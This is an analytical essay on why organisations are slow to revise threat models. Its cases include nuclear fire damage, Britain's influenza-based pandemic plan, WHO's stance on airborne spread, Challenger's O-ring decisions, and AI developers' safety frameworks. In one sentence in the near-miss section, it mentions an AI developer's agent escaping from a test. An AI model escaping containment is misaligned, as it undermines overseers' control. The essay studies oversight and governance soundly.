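In an invented example, one weapon has an 80% chance of destroying a target by blast, and the plan requires 90%. A planner who counts only blast needs two weapons. If fire would destroy half of the targets that survive the blast, one weapon is enough. A planner who can't tell whether a particular building will burn may reasonably enter zero for fire damage to be sure of destroying it. But zero is far too low for someone estimating civilian deaths or deciding how many weapons to buy. Frankel and colleagues accept that a broad assessment could include a statistical estimate of fire damage.

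The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, proposed other motives, suggesting that planners found firestorms too horrible to contemplate or feared that the public would. Eden (2006) replied in *Response to My Critics* that she had considered both ideas but had found no particular sensitivity in the military about fire and no fear that details of the calculations would reach the public. She allowed that a study of senior officers might find more.

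A 1957 letter by John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, fits her account less well. Morse described a Pentagon study that criticised planners for overlooking "bonus" effects and concluded that smaller weapons would be enough. According to Burr, Morse noted that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. Officials who had merely failed to see the study's point would have had no reason to destroy it. However, Morse mentioned fallout, not fire, and a single letter can't show what motivated the planners for the next 35 years.

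The science is less settled than Eden's book assumes. She chose to treat it as settled because Postol and Brode had persuaded her, and she acknowledged the risk that they were wrong. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an expert committee treats fire as a key outcome of a nuclear explosion, but says a firestorm also needs plenty of fuel, favourable weather and widespread ignition. The committee found relatively large uncertainties about fires and their emissions. It was mainly interested in how smoke would affect the climate, which is harder to predict than whether a city near the explosion would burn.

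Eden's frame is most convincing for the 1950s, when testers could have studied fire but took care to prevent it. It also helps explain Colley, who accepted that there would be fires but considered them irrelevant to his job. Whether he was wrong to cancel the research depends on how good Brode's method was, which specialists still dispute. Another review, Bakich's *Whole World on Fire*, adds that frames resist change most when failing to change has no large or immediate consequences. Nuclear planners never had to compare their predictions with the results of a war.

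### The competency trap

A frame can keep people from considering an alternative, but people who consider one and try it fairly may still make the wrong choice. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a "competency trap", in which an organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and becomes better at it. It never gains enough experience with a superior procedure to make switching worthwhile.

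Suppose a practised routine yields 8 units each time. A new routine yields 5 at first and improves by 1 with each use, up to 12.

| Use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old routine | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| New routine | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Total gain or loss from switching | −3 | −5 | −6 | −6 | −5 | −3 | 0 | +4 |

A manager who picks whichever routine currently gives better results will keep the old one, which yields 8, over the new one, which yields 5. A more open-minded manager might try the new routine twice, get 5 and then 6, and go back. An organisation reaches 12 only if it tolerates the poorer results for long enough. In this example, it recovers its losses by the seventh use and after that gains 4 units more per use than the old routine would give.

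According to Levitt and March, the trap is less likely when the new routine has much more potential than the old one, or when the organisation gets better at the new routine quickly. If the new routine improved by 3 units with each use, it would match the old one on the second attempt. The trap is more likely when the organisation is quick to choose between routines, because it will drop the new one after disappointing results, before anyone has practised it.

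Unlike the reputation problem, this one also affects new managers, who have no past decisions to defend but see the same 8 and 5 and make the same choice. Replacing the manager therefore helps little unless the successor is willing to judge the new routine by what it could yield after practice.

In 1960 a fire forecast would have looked poor next to a blast forecast that analysts had been refining for a decade. The way to improve fire forecasts was to make poor ones and check them against tests. The Defense Nuclear Agency later gave Brode time to develop his method outside the planning staff, which shielded it from comparison with blast forecasts for several years. His method then competed with the blast system for a place in the war plan and lost.

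### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

When Covid-19 arrived, the UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was for influenza. It assumed that a new virus would spread too fast to stop, so it concentrated on treating the sick with antiviral drugs, obtaining a vaccine and keeping essential services running. This made sense for influenza, which people often pass on within two or three days of catching it. By the time an infected person's contacts are traced, they may have infected others.

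Covid-19 usually took longer than influenza to pass from one person to the next, which gave contact tracers a better chance of reaching people before they infected others. In early 2020 there was no vaccine or proven antiviral drug for it. In the July 2024 report on its first module, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It criticised the lack of a test, trace and isolate system that officials could expand quickly, and found that the government had virtually abandoned its 2011 influenza strategy when the pandemic began.

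Officials knew that other diseases could cause epidemics. SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and MERS, caused by another, had emerged in 2012. The government's 2017 National Risk Register had separate entries for emerging infectious diseases, with a likely toll of up to 100 deaths, and pandemic influenza, with a range of 20,000 to 750,000. A reader of the register would have prepared for a small outbreak of a new disease or a huge outbreak of influenza, but neither entry covered a huge outbreak of a new disease.

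Exercises did little to correct this. In October 2016, Exercise Cygnus tested the response to a severe influenza pandemic. It exposed weaknesses, including in social care, but because the scenario assumed influenza, participants could not discover that this assumption was wrong. Exercise Alice, held earlier that year, did involve a hypothetical MERS outbreak in England, and participants discussed protective equipment, quarantine and contact tracing. The Inquiry found that officials had failed to learn enough from such exercises.

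South Korea learned more from a real outbreak. In 2015 MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38, and the government afterwards strengthened its arrangements for testing and contact tracing. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that experience with a different disease can produce a different routine.

British officials had also learned from experience, in their case with influenza. The 2011 strategy incorporated lessons from the fairly mild 2009 swine flu pandemic, and so improved a plan for the same kind of threat. Levitt and March observe that organisations can change their routines without changing the beliefs behind them. A government that revises its influenza plan after every influenza pandemic is learning, but only in a narrow sense.

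The planners reasonably put influenza first, because it had caused four pandemics since 1918 and will probably cause more. Their mistake was to assume, without checking what would have to change, that plans for influenza could be adapted to anything else. By the benchmark for when to revise a threat model, even a modest chance of a coronavirus pandemic would have justified paying for a testing system that could be expanded.

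The evidence points to expert habit much more than to prestige. The Inquiry blamed "groupthink" among advisers and a narrow range of advice to ministers. The government also dropped the strategy within weeks of needing it, and people whose standing depended on the strategy would not have abandoned it so quickly. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that the doctrine had been to deal with the consequences of a disaster instead of preventing it. Former ministers have an interest in blaming a shared doctrine, though, because doing so spreads the responsibility. Money and attention also mattered. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic planning, and an understaffed office would have been slow to rewrite the strategy even if its staff had seen the need.

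### The World Health Organization and airborne transmission

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. Its advice focused on droplets, bits of saliva and mucus that fall to the ground within a metre or so. People could avoid these by keeping their distance, washing their hands and not touching their faces. If the virus also travelled in aerosols, particles that float, ventilation and better masks would matter much more, and a metre or two indoors would give less protection than the advice implied.

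*What Were the Historical Reasons for the Resistance to Recognizing Airborne Transmission During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Jimenez et al., 2022) traces the mistake to 1910, when Charles Chapin, an influential American public-health official, argued that most respiratory infections spread by contact and droplets. Doctors had once blamed many diseases on bad air, but had since learned that cholera spread through water and malaria through mosquitoes. Chapin also worried that people who feared the air would not bother to avoid contact. His view became the standard one, and for the next five decades experts thought airborne transmission was negligible or minor for all the major respiratory diseases. In 1962 researchers demonstrated that tuberculosis was airborne, but experts treated it as one of a few exceptions.

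People catch respiratory infections most easily at close range, and experts mistakenly took this as evidence for the standard view that droplets spread them. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, as cigarette smoke is near a smoker, so easier infection at close range is consistent with both routes. Experts accepted a disease as airborne only when it infected people who had not shared a room with the patient. A disease that spreads mainly through shared air in the same room would usually fail this test.

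The official definitions made this harder to notice. WHO drew the line between droplets and airborne particles at 5 micrometres (0.005 mm). In still air, a particle of that size takes about half an hour to fall from head height to the floor, and much larger ones can float long enough for someone nearby to inhale them. Anyone using this definition would classify many floating particles as droplets and conclude that they fell quickly.

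Much of this is evidence of habit. The error was a century old and appeared in textbooks and hospital rules. Other bodies shared it, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which also took until 2021 to fully recognise the role of inhalation. Officials at these agencies had not made the original mistake and had no personal stake in defending Chapin. But agencies may copy one another to avoid blame, so their agreement doesn't rule out concern for reputation.

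Habit is a weaker explanation for WHO's response after July 2020, when 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne transmission. By then WHO had the evidence. That month it accepted that short-range airborne spread in crowded indoor spaces could not be ruled out. In April 2021 it described inhalation as a route of infection, and in December 2021 it plainly used the word "airborne". An organisation protecting its credibility might well revise its position through small changes in wording like these. In November 2022, shortly before leaving her post as WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan said the organisation should have called the virus airborne much earlier.

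A cautious committee might have moved at the same pace for other reasons. Early in the pandemic, hospitals were short of respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter small particles, and declaring the virus airborne would have implied that every health worker needed one. No public record establishes how much weight WHO's advisers gave to these shortages, the strength of the evidence or the embarrassment of a reversal. Lidia Morawska, who led the open letter, also co-wrote the history by Jimenez and colleagues, so it is partly one side's account. Habit probably explains WHO's initial position, while prestige is a plausible but unproven reason for how slowly it moved.

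In April 2024 WHO published new terms after a long consultation with experts from several fields. It dropped the 5-micrometre cutoff and grouped all the particles that infected people breathe, cough or sneeze out under "infectious respiratory particles". The new terms distinguish particles that someone inhales from those that land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. An investigator using them has to ask how a particle reached the patient, which had seemed clear from its size under the old cutoff.

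### A company that kept a superseded belief

Polaroid's history suggests that competition does not reliably cure these habits in firms, even though it exposes them to a risk of failure that public bodies rarely face. The company invented instant photography, sold its cameras cheaply and made its money on film. *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how Polaroid responded to digital imaging, which threatened to make film unnecessary.

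By 1989 Polaroid was spending 42% of its research and development budget on digital imaging, and by 1992 its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera. But the company did not sell one until 1996, when dozens of other firms were already in the market. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

A competency trap in the technical sense can't explain this, because Polaroid's engineers had practised the new routine and were good at it. Tripsas and Gavetti blame senior managers' belief about how a photography company makes money. The managers expected customers to want a printed picture and profits to come from the material it was printed on, so a camera that used no film seemed to them to lack the part that made money. One employee recalled managers asking why they should accept a 38% margin on digital products when film earned 70%.

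Digital cameras did turn out to have thin margins, so the managers were right to doubt that hardware would replace the profits from film. But they compared a 38% margin on digital with 70% on film as if film would keep earning 70%. It would have been more useful to compare the 38% with what film would earn once customers had bought digital cameras from other companies. Polaroid's film sales stayed strong for years after the threat appeared, which made the old belief look sound.

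Personal reputation probably isn't the main reason. In 1995 Polaroid appointed Gary DiCamillo, its first chief executive from outside the company. He changed much of its management and its approach to developing products, yet he still believed the business needed something customers would use up and buy again. He had no earlier decision of his own at Polaroid to defend. The study covers one firm and relies partly on people's memories, so it doesn't show how common such cases are, but one case is enough to show that the prospect of losing money doesn't guarantee that a company will revise its assumptions.

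### When danger makes organisations more rigid

Levitt and March describe organisations using a routine less after it fails and searching for alternatives. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a serious threat can have the opposite effect. People under threat pay attention to fewer sources of information and rely more on what they already know, and leaders make more of the decisions themselves. The organisation then falls back on the response it has practised most, a pattern they called threat rigidity.

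Falling back on a practised response under threat can be useful. A fire crew facing an ordinary house fire does well to follow its drill without debate. The drill becomes dangerous when the fire involves a chemical that reacts with water, because the crew follows it just as firmly and is less likely to notice the difference. Threat rigidity therefore predicts that people will hold to old routines instead of learning when a danger is severe, differs in kind from earlier ones and resembles them enough to trigger the practised response. A mild setback is more likely to prompt a search for something better, because it leaves people time to look around.

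Staw and colleagues built their theory from research on individuals, groups and organisations under stress, and did not test it on organisations revising threat models. Some other research conflicts with their theory. In many decision experiments, people take bigger risks when facing a loss than when facing a gain, which would lead a threatened organisation to try something bold.

Weeks (2017), in *Threat Rigidity in Cybersecurity*, applies the idea to security staff who win support by spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt. Weeks argues that when staff frighten an organisation out of proportion to the threat, it responds rigidly and performs worse. The audience also grows tired of alarms, which damages the credibility of whoever raises them. If that is right, someone who wants an organisation to notice a new threat may do better to raise it calmly, before there is an emergency.

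The two public-health cases give the theory mixed support. In early March 2020 the British government worked through stages that it had adapted from influenza planning, and on 12 March it stopped routine contact tracing in the community, partly because it could not test enough people. That looks like a practised response to the wrong disease, but eleven days later the government ordered a national lockdown, which the 2011 strategy had not planned for. It therefore abandoned its old routine faster in the emergency than it had in years of calm. WHO's flat denial in March 2020 fits the theory better, since it came as cases were rising steeply and repeated an existing belief among infection-control experts. However, they had held that belief before the emergency, so habit alone would have produced the same statement.

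## Missing feedback and documents that part from practice

Most organisations that guard against disasters get more feedback than the nuclear planners did. But when disasters are rare, feedback arrives slowly, and a long run of safe years proves less than people tend to think.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

When NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times and always come back. If every flight had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster and no flight affected the next, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

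Statisticians often estimate the highest loss rate that still fits a perfect record reasonably well by finding the value of *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

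For 24 flights the rule gives 12.5%, and the exact calculation gives 11.7%. NASA's perfect record was therefore compatible with losing a shuttle every eight or nine flights, and also with hardly any risk. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

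The flight record could not settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before those flights should have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after them.

Experience with other rockets was more informative. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

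The engineers didn't agree among themselves either. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA lost two of the shuttle's 135 missions before retiring it in 2011, or about 1 in 68. NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle over those years, so this rate doesn't measure the risk in 1986 exactly, but it is far closer to the pessimistic engineers' estimates than to the managers'.

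### Near misses

An organisation that counts only disasters ignores most of its evidence. Feynman pointed out that if the risk of losing a space shuttle was anywhere near 1 in 100, flights should also have shown damage and narrow escapes. They had shown both, as hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the two booster rockets.

Suppose a booster is either sturdy or fragile, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. A sturdy booster's seals are damaged on 5% of flights, and the damage destroys the shuttle in 1 of every 100 cases. A fragile booster's seals are damaged on 30% of flights, and the damage destroys the shuttle in 1 of every 10 cases. A shuttle then lands safely with damaged seals. If the observer records only the safe landing, the estimated chance that the booster is fragile falls slightly, to 49%, but if the observer also records the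 damage, it rises to 85%.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people interpret near misses, where only luck prevents a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure.

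In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather or wait. Everybody received data on how likely the rover was to fail, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, and concluded that the near misses had made participants feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds of failure. A lower estimate could have made driving on reasonable, if the near misses had taught participants that the rover was tougher than the data implied. The rover was imaginary and no careers or lives were at stake, so the experiment is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is at a real agency.

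A follow-up study, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), found that near misses can also make people more cautious. Its scenarios included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more precautions. Whoever writes the incident report can therefore influence what the organisation learns, including when an AI developer's agent escapes from a test without doing much damage.

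### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident described NASA managers who had broken rules and suppressed warnings to keep to a launch schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed this and chose the accident as a case study of misconduct. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she changed her mind when she found in the archives that several supposed violations had followed NASA's rules.

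After a 1985 flight came back with extensive O-ring damage, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each remaining flight. At NASA, a launch constraint meant that a part needed an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review. Commission members, however, thought the manager had ignored a ban on flying.

Vaughan's explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal. When a shuttle returned with O-ring damage, engineers treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and decided how much damage was tolerable. After the next flight came back safely, that limit became a precedent. If worse damage turned up later, they judged it against the new limit instead of the original expectation that the seals would not erode at all. Managers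 and engineers made these decisions together, and each decision had a written justification.

Feynman's appendix describes how officials misjudged the O-rings' safety margin. On one flight, erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Even if the bridge stays up, it has no safety margin, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

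NASA also loosened its standards for the blades of a fuel pump in the main engines. The original rule seems to have been that two samples must run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. When blades cracked, NASA dropped the twofold margin and set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Someone who checked only whether the engines met the current criteria would have found no problem.

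Feynman found no such decline in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each version as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error as serious even though it had harmed nobody. This gave the engineers regular feedback without waiting for an accident. By 1986 managers were suggesting cuts to this testing because it so rarely found errors.

### Structural secrecy

Everyone involved with the boosters knew about the O-ring damage, but they failed to recognise how serious it was. Vaughan blames structural secrecy, her term for how the structures of an organisation and its safety regulation can hide the seriousness of a problem, even when nobody is concealing anything, by affecting what information reaches people and how they interpret it.

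NASA reviewed each launch in four stages. Engineers at the lowest stage argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the time the case for the boosters reached the top, it was two pages long, took ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data and doubts. Outside safety officials were more independent but inspected only occasionally and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

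Official language also hid the danger. NASA printed "acceptable risk" on the risk assessments for every part of the shuttle, because it assumed in its procedures that some risk would always remain. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned of "catastrophe" in a memo. NASA used that word as a formal category for the worst possible consequence of a failure, and over 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters, though the commission saw his warning as a desperate plea.

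Engineers also saw the evidence piecemeal. After they made a fix, several flights would come back undamaged and the problem would seem solved. Some damage appeared to have an unusual cause that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, people got used to it. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

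In Vaughan's view, the commission made a similar mistake. It had three months, so it relied on investigators to summarise a huge archive and choose witnesses. It heard only the seven working engineers who had opposed launching, out of the 15 who took part in a teleconference on the eve of the launch.

### Mistake or choice?

The teleconference is the hardest event for Vaughan to explain. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The cold stiffened the O-rings, hot gas burned through a joint, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan argues that the engineers lacked the data NASA's procedures required, so both sides reached a terrible decision by following the rules.

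In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) found Vaughan's 1996 book mostly persuasive but raised the serious objection that showing people followed the rules doesn't show they were honest, because they could have used the rules as cover. Vaughan also had fairly little access to events inside Thiokol. Its engineers recommended against launching even though they lacked firm data, which was extremely unusual, so they may have been worried for longer than their paperwork suggests. They spoke up only after NASA asked, and a contractor has reason not to alarm its customer.

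Others objected that Vaughan's account leaves no room for choice. Boisjoly told her that she made the engineers sound like puppets. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, used her own evidence to argue that the result was not a mere mistake. Top officials had cut safety staff and testing, and by her account they had "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system. He added that NASA had picked Thiokol's booster although it ranked last of four designs for engineering.

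Both explanations can be right about different people. Senior officials chose to spend less on safety, and engineers several levels below them could then misjudge the O-rings in good faith. The distinction affects how to prevent a repeat. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argued that penalties don't deter people for whom a deviation has become normal. Penalties could still deter an executive who knowingly cuts a testing budget.

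Vaughan ended her 1996 book by observing that NASA was cutting costs again and that few senior people who remembered Challenger were left. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. There had been 87 safe flights since Challenger, which by the rule of three lowered the upper bound on the loss rate only to about 3.4%. The investigation board's findings echoed Vaughan's, but she had worked with the board, so they aren't independent confirmation. The accident itself still supports her account, because the same pattern recurred under mostly different managers.

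### Rules kept apart from the work

Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their figure of 1 in 100,000. If they did, they were remarkably out of touch with their engineers, which fits structural secrecy. He suggested they might instead have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection so that it would keep funding the agency, in which case the figure wasn't meant to guide launches.

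Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) offers a general explanation for documents of this kind. Many organisations need outsiders to regard them as properly run, so they adopt the offices, procedures and policies that outsiders expect. These often fit the work badly. Enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work, and checking closely whether anyone followed them would create a public record of the mismatch. The organisation therefore keeps the formal rules, lets staff work informally and avoids close checks, so the gap between its rules and its practice lasts. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling.

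They expected decoupled organisations to inspect as little as possible and to keep data on results out of view. Hospitals, they wrote, try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders often cooperate, since a government that funds a programme may not want to know that it doesn't work. This isn't necessarily fraud, and staff who take the rules seriously as ideals may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. The article is theoretical, and its examples are illustrations rather than measurements.

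Decoupling should be weaker where customers can judge the product. It is easier, for example, for a driver to tell whether a car runs than for an employer to tell what a school-leaver learned. Competing firms can still decouple, because protection against rare disasters is hard to judge even when the firm's main product isn't. An airline passenger learns within hours whether the flight was punctual, but learns almost nothing about the chance of a crash from one safe landing.

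The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson took the idea further in his 1989 book *The Organization of Hypocrisy*. Organisations can't meet every demand made of them, so they may satisfy some people with what they say, others with what they decide, and others with what they do. A water company might promise campaigners cleaner rivers, adopt a strict target for fifteen years' time, and please its customers by keeping bills low and replacing few pipes. Under ordinary decoupling, the promise would have little to do with how many pipes the company replaces, whereas in organised hypocrisy it makes replacing few pipes easier, because it calms the people who would have complained. A firm promise can therefore be a sign of weak action, although a company may also make one because it means to keep it.

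### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle. He calls them fantasy documents, plans that have no real chance of working but reassure the public, and the organisation itself, that someone is in control. One of his cases is the oil spill plans written for Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989.

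BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico is a later example. In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well killed 11 workers and released oil for 87 days. BP had claimed in the plan that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day with standard equipment, several times what the well released daily. Crews skimmed only about 3% of the oil from the sea. The plan also covered walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live in the Gulf, and its emergency contacts included a marine biologist who had died years earlier.

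Other oil companies had made some of the same errors, because they too had pasted in text from older plans for the Arctic. Their threat model was out of date in an unusual way, because it had been written for a different sea. Any biologist could have corrected it in an afternoon, so the effort of revising it can't explain why it survived. Probably nobody at the companies or the regulator was using the plans to prepare for a spill, as one would expect from Meyer and Rowan's argument. Carelessness would also explain the walruses, but people are seldom so careless with documents they rely on.

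Holan (2010), in *Exxon oil spill clean-up plan has long, detailed media-relations section*, rated as mostly true a claim from a congressional hearing that ExxonMobil's Gulf oil spill plan had 40 pages on dealing with the media and nine on cleaning up oil. Page counts are weak evidence, because a short technical plan can be a good one. A better test is whether the organisation has bought the equipment, trained the people and held drills it could fail.

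According to Grist (2010), Clarke would apply the label "fantasy document" to most corporate contingency plans. This claim is hard to verify because most of the disasters these plans describe never happen. Using the label so broadly also risks treating every optimistic plan as written for show, when some planners have no past cases to learn from.

### What each mechanism predicts about revisions

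These explanations imply different patterns in how an organisation revises its threat model and what it tells outsiders about the revisions. Where feedback is missing, revisions should cluster after visible disasters. Where deviance has become normal, limits should loosen in small steps, each with a recorded reason. Five revisions that each relax a limit by 20% make it about two and a half times as loose, but a reader who compares each version only with the previous one will never see a large change.

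Structural secrecy predicts uneven gaps in what the organisation reports. People who summarise a revision leave out changes that another team made or that nobody reported up to them, so they should omit improvements as readily as retreats. Decoupling predicts biased omissions, because an organisation that uses the document to maintain outsiders' confidence will announce the changes that make it stricter and leave out those that make it weaker. In a fantasy document, even the announced changes should have little effect on budgets, equipment or training.

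Suppose an organisation makes 40 changes to a policy, half of them stricter and half looser, and mentions 24 in its summary:

| | Stricter changes mentioned | Looser changes mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of structural secrecy | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Typical of decoupling | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Both rows have the same number of omissions, so only the direction of the omissions can tell the explanations apart. Outsiders can do this count for AI developers' safety frameworks because successive versions are public.

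An even split in the count would be fairly strong evidence against decoupling, but a lopsided one would still have several possible explanations. Honest summarising can also favour good news, as it did when NASA's reviewers removed doubts and contradictory data while shortening the case for each launch. An official afraid of losing credibility would hide the same changes as a decoupled organisation. Stricter rules may also be easier to describe than deleted sentences, since a new test has a name.

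## How AI developers revise their risk models and report the changes

Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts seven that had replaced theirs at least once by September 2026. Most of the old versions are still available, so outsiders can compare what a developer changed with what it announced. Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more often than any other developer. The first version appeared in September 2023, and the ninth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

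### From a threat to a new policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has capability thresholds for four kinds of danger. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

A similar threshold added in March 2025 applied to models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. The current version rests on a more specific threat model, in which the main obstacle to a new weapon is a shortage of experts and the danger is a model that can take their place. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do everything from designing the weapon to spreading it, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes,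 and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of Covid-19.

Anthropic also defines "otherwise" by comparing the model with a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. If this baseline moved forward each year, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold because a competitor's model already gave the same help.

Anthropic tests its models against the thresholds and publishes the results in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts assess the models and draft the report, which must cover the threat models, the test results, the safeguards, the risk that remains and whether the benefits justify it. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do with the models. They inform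 the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. The policy sets no date for its own review, and the officer proposes updates "as needed".

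The same two people judge models against a threshold and propose moving it. They probably know best when a threshold is badly set, but they also have the most to gain from moving one that blocks a release, and only the board can refuse them.

Anthropic reported the new weapons threshold in stages. On 26 May 2026 it published version 3.3 with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion. Anthropic gave the threshold one line in the change log, saying it would now "better track the threat model of concern". Someone who read only that line would not have learned whether the threshold had become easier or harder to cross. On 8 June Anthropic made a matching change to a separate document about its legal obligations. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on the updated threshold.

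### A testing rule that changed twice

Testing can also lead a developer to change the rules for testing. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required between the tested model and a dangerous one.

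Version 2.0, published the same month, extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said that the short deadline had led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones, and that nobody knew enough to calculate a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, but NASA's engineers also had a written reason each time they accepted more damage to the shuttle's O-rings. They gave those reasons in internal reviews, whereas Anthropic published its shortfalls along with the relaxed rules, so outsiders could object.

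The next change, to the rule on when a model needs a full assessment, was harder to spot. Version 2.2 required an assessment after six months of improvements to a model, or sooner if its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this rule with the schedule for Risk Reports. Anthropic announced the schedule, but Zhu found no statement that the fourfold trigger had been removed.

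Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, so the loss is smaller than it looks. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, whereas staff could have held the company to a number.

### Review from outside

Anthropic must commission a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

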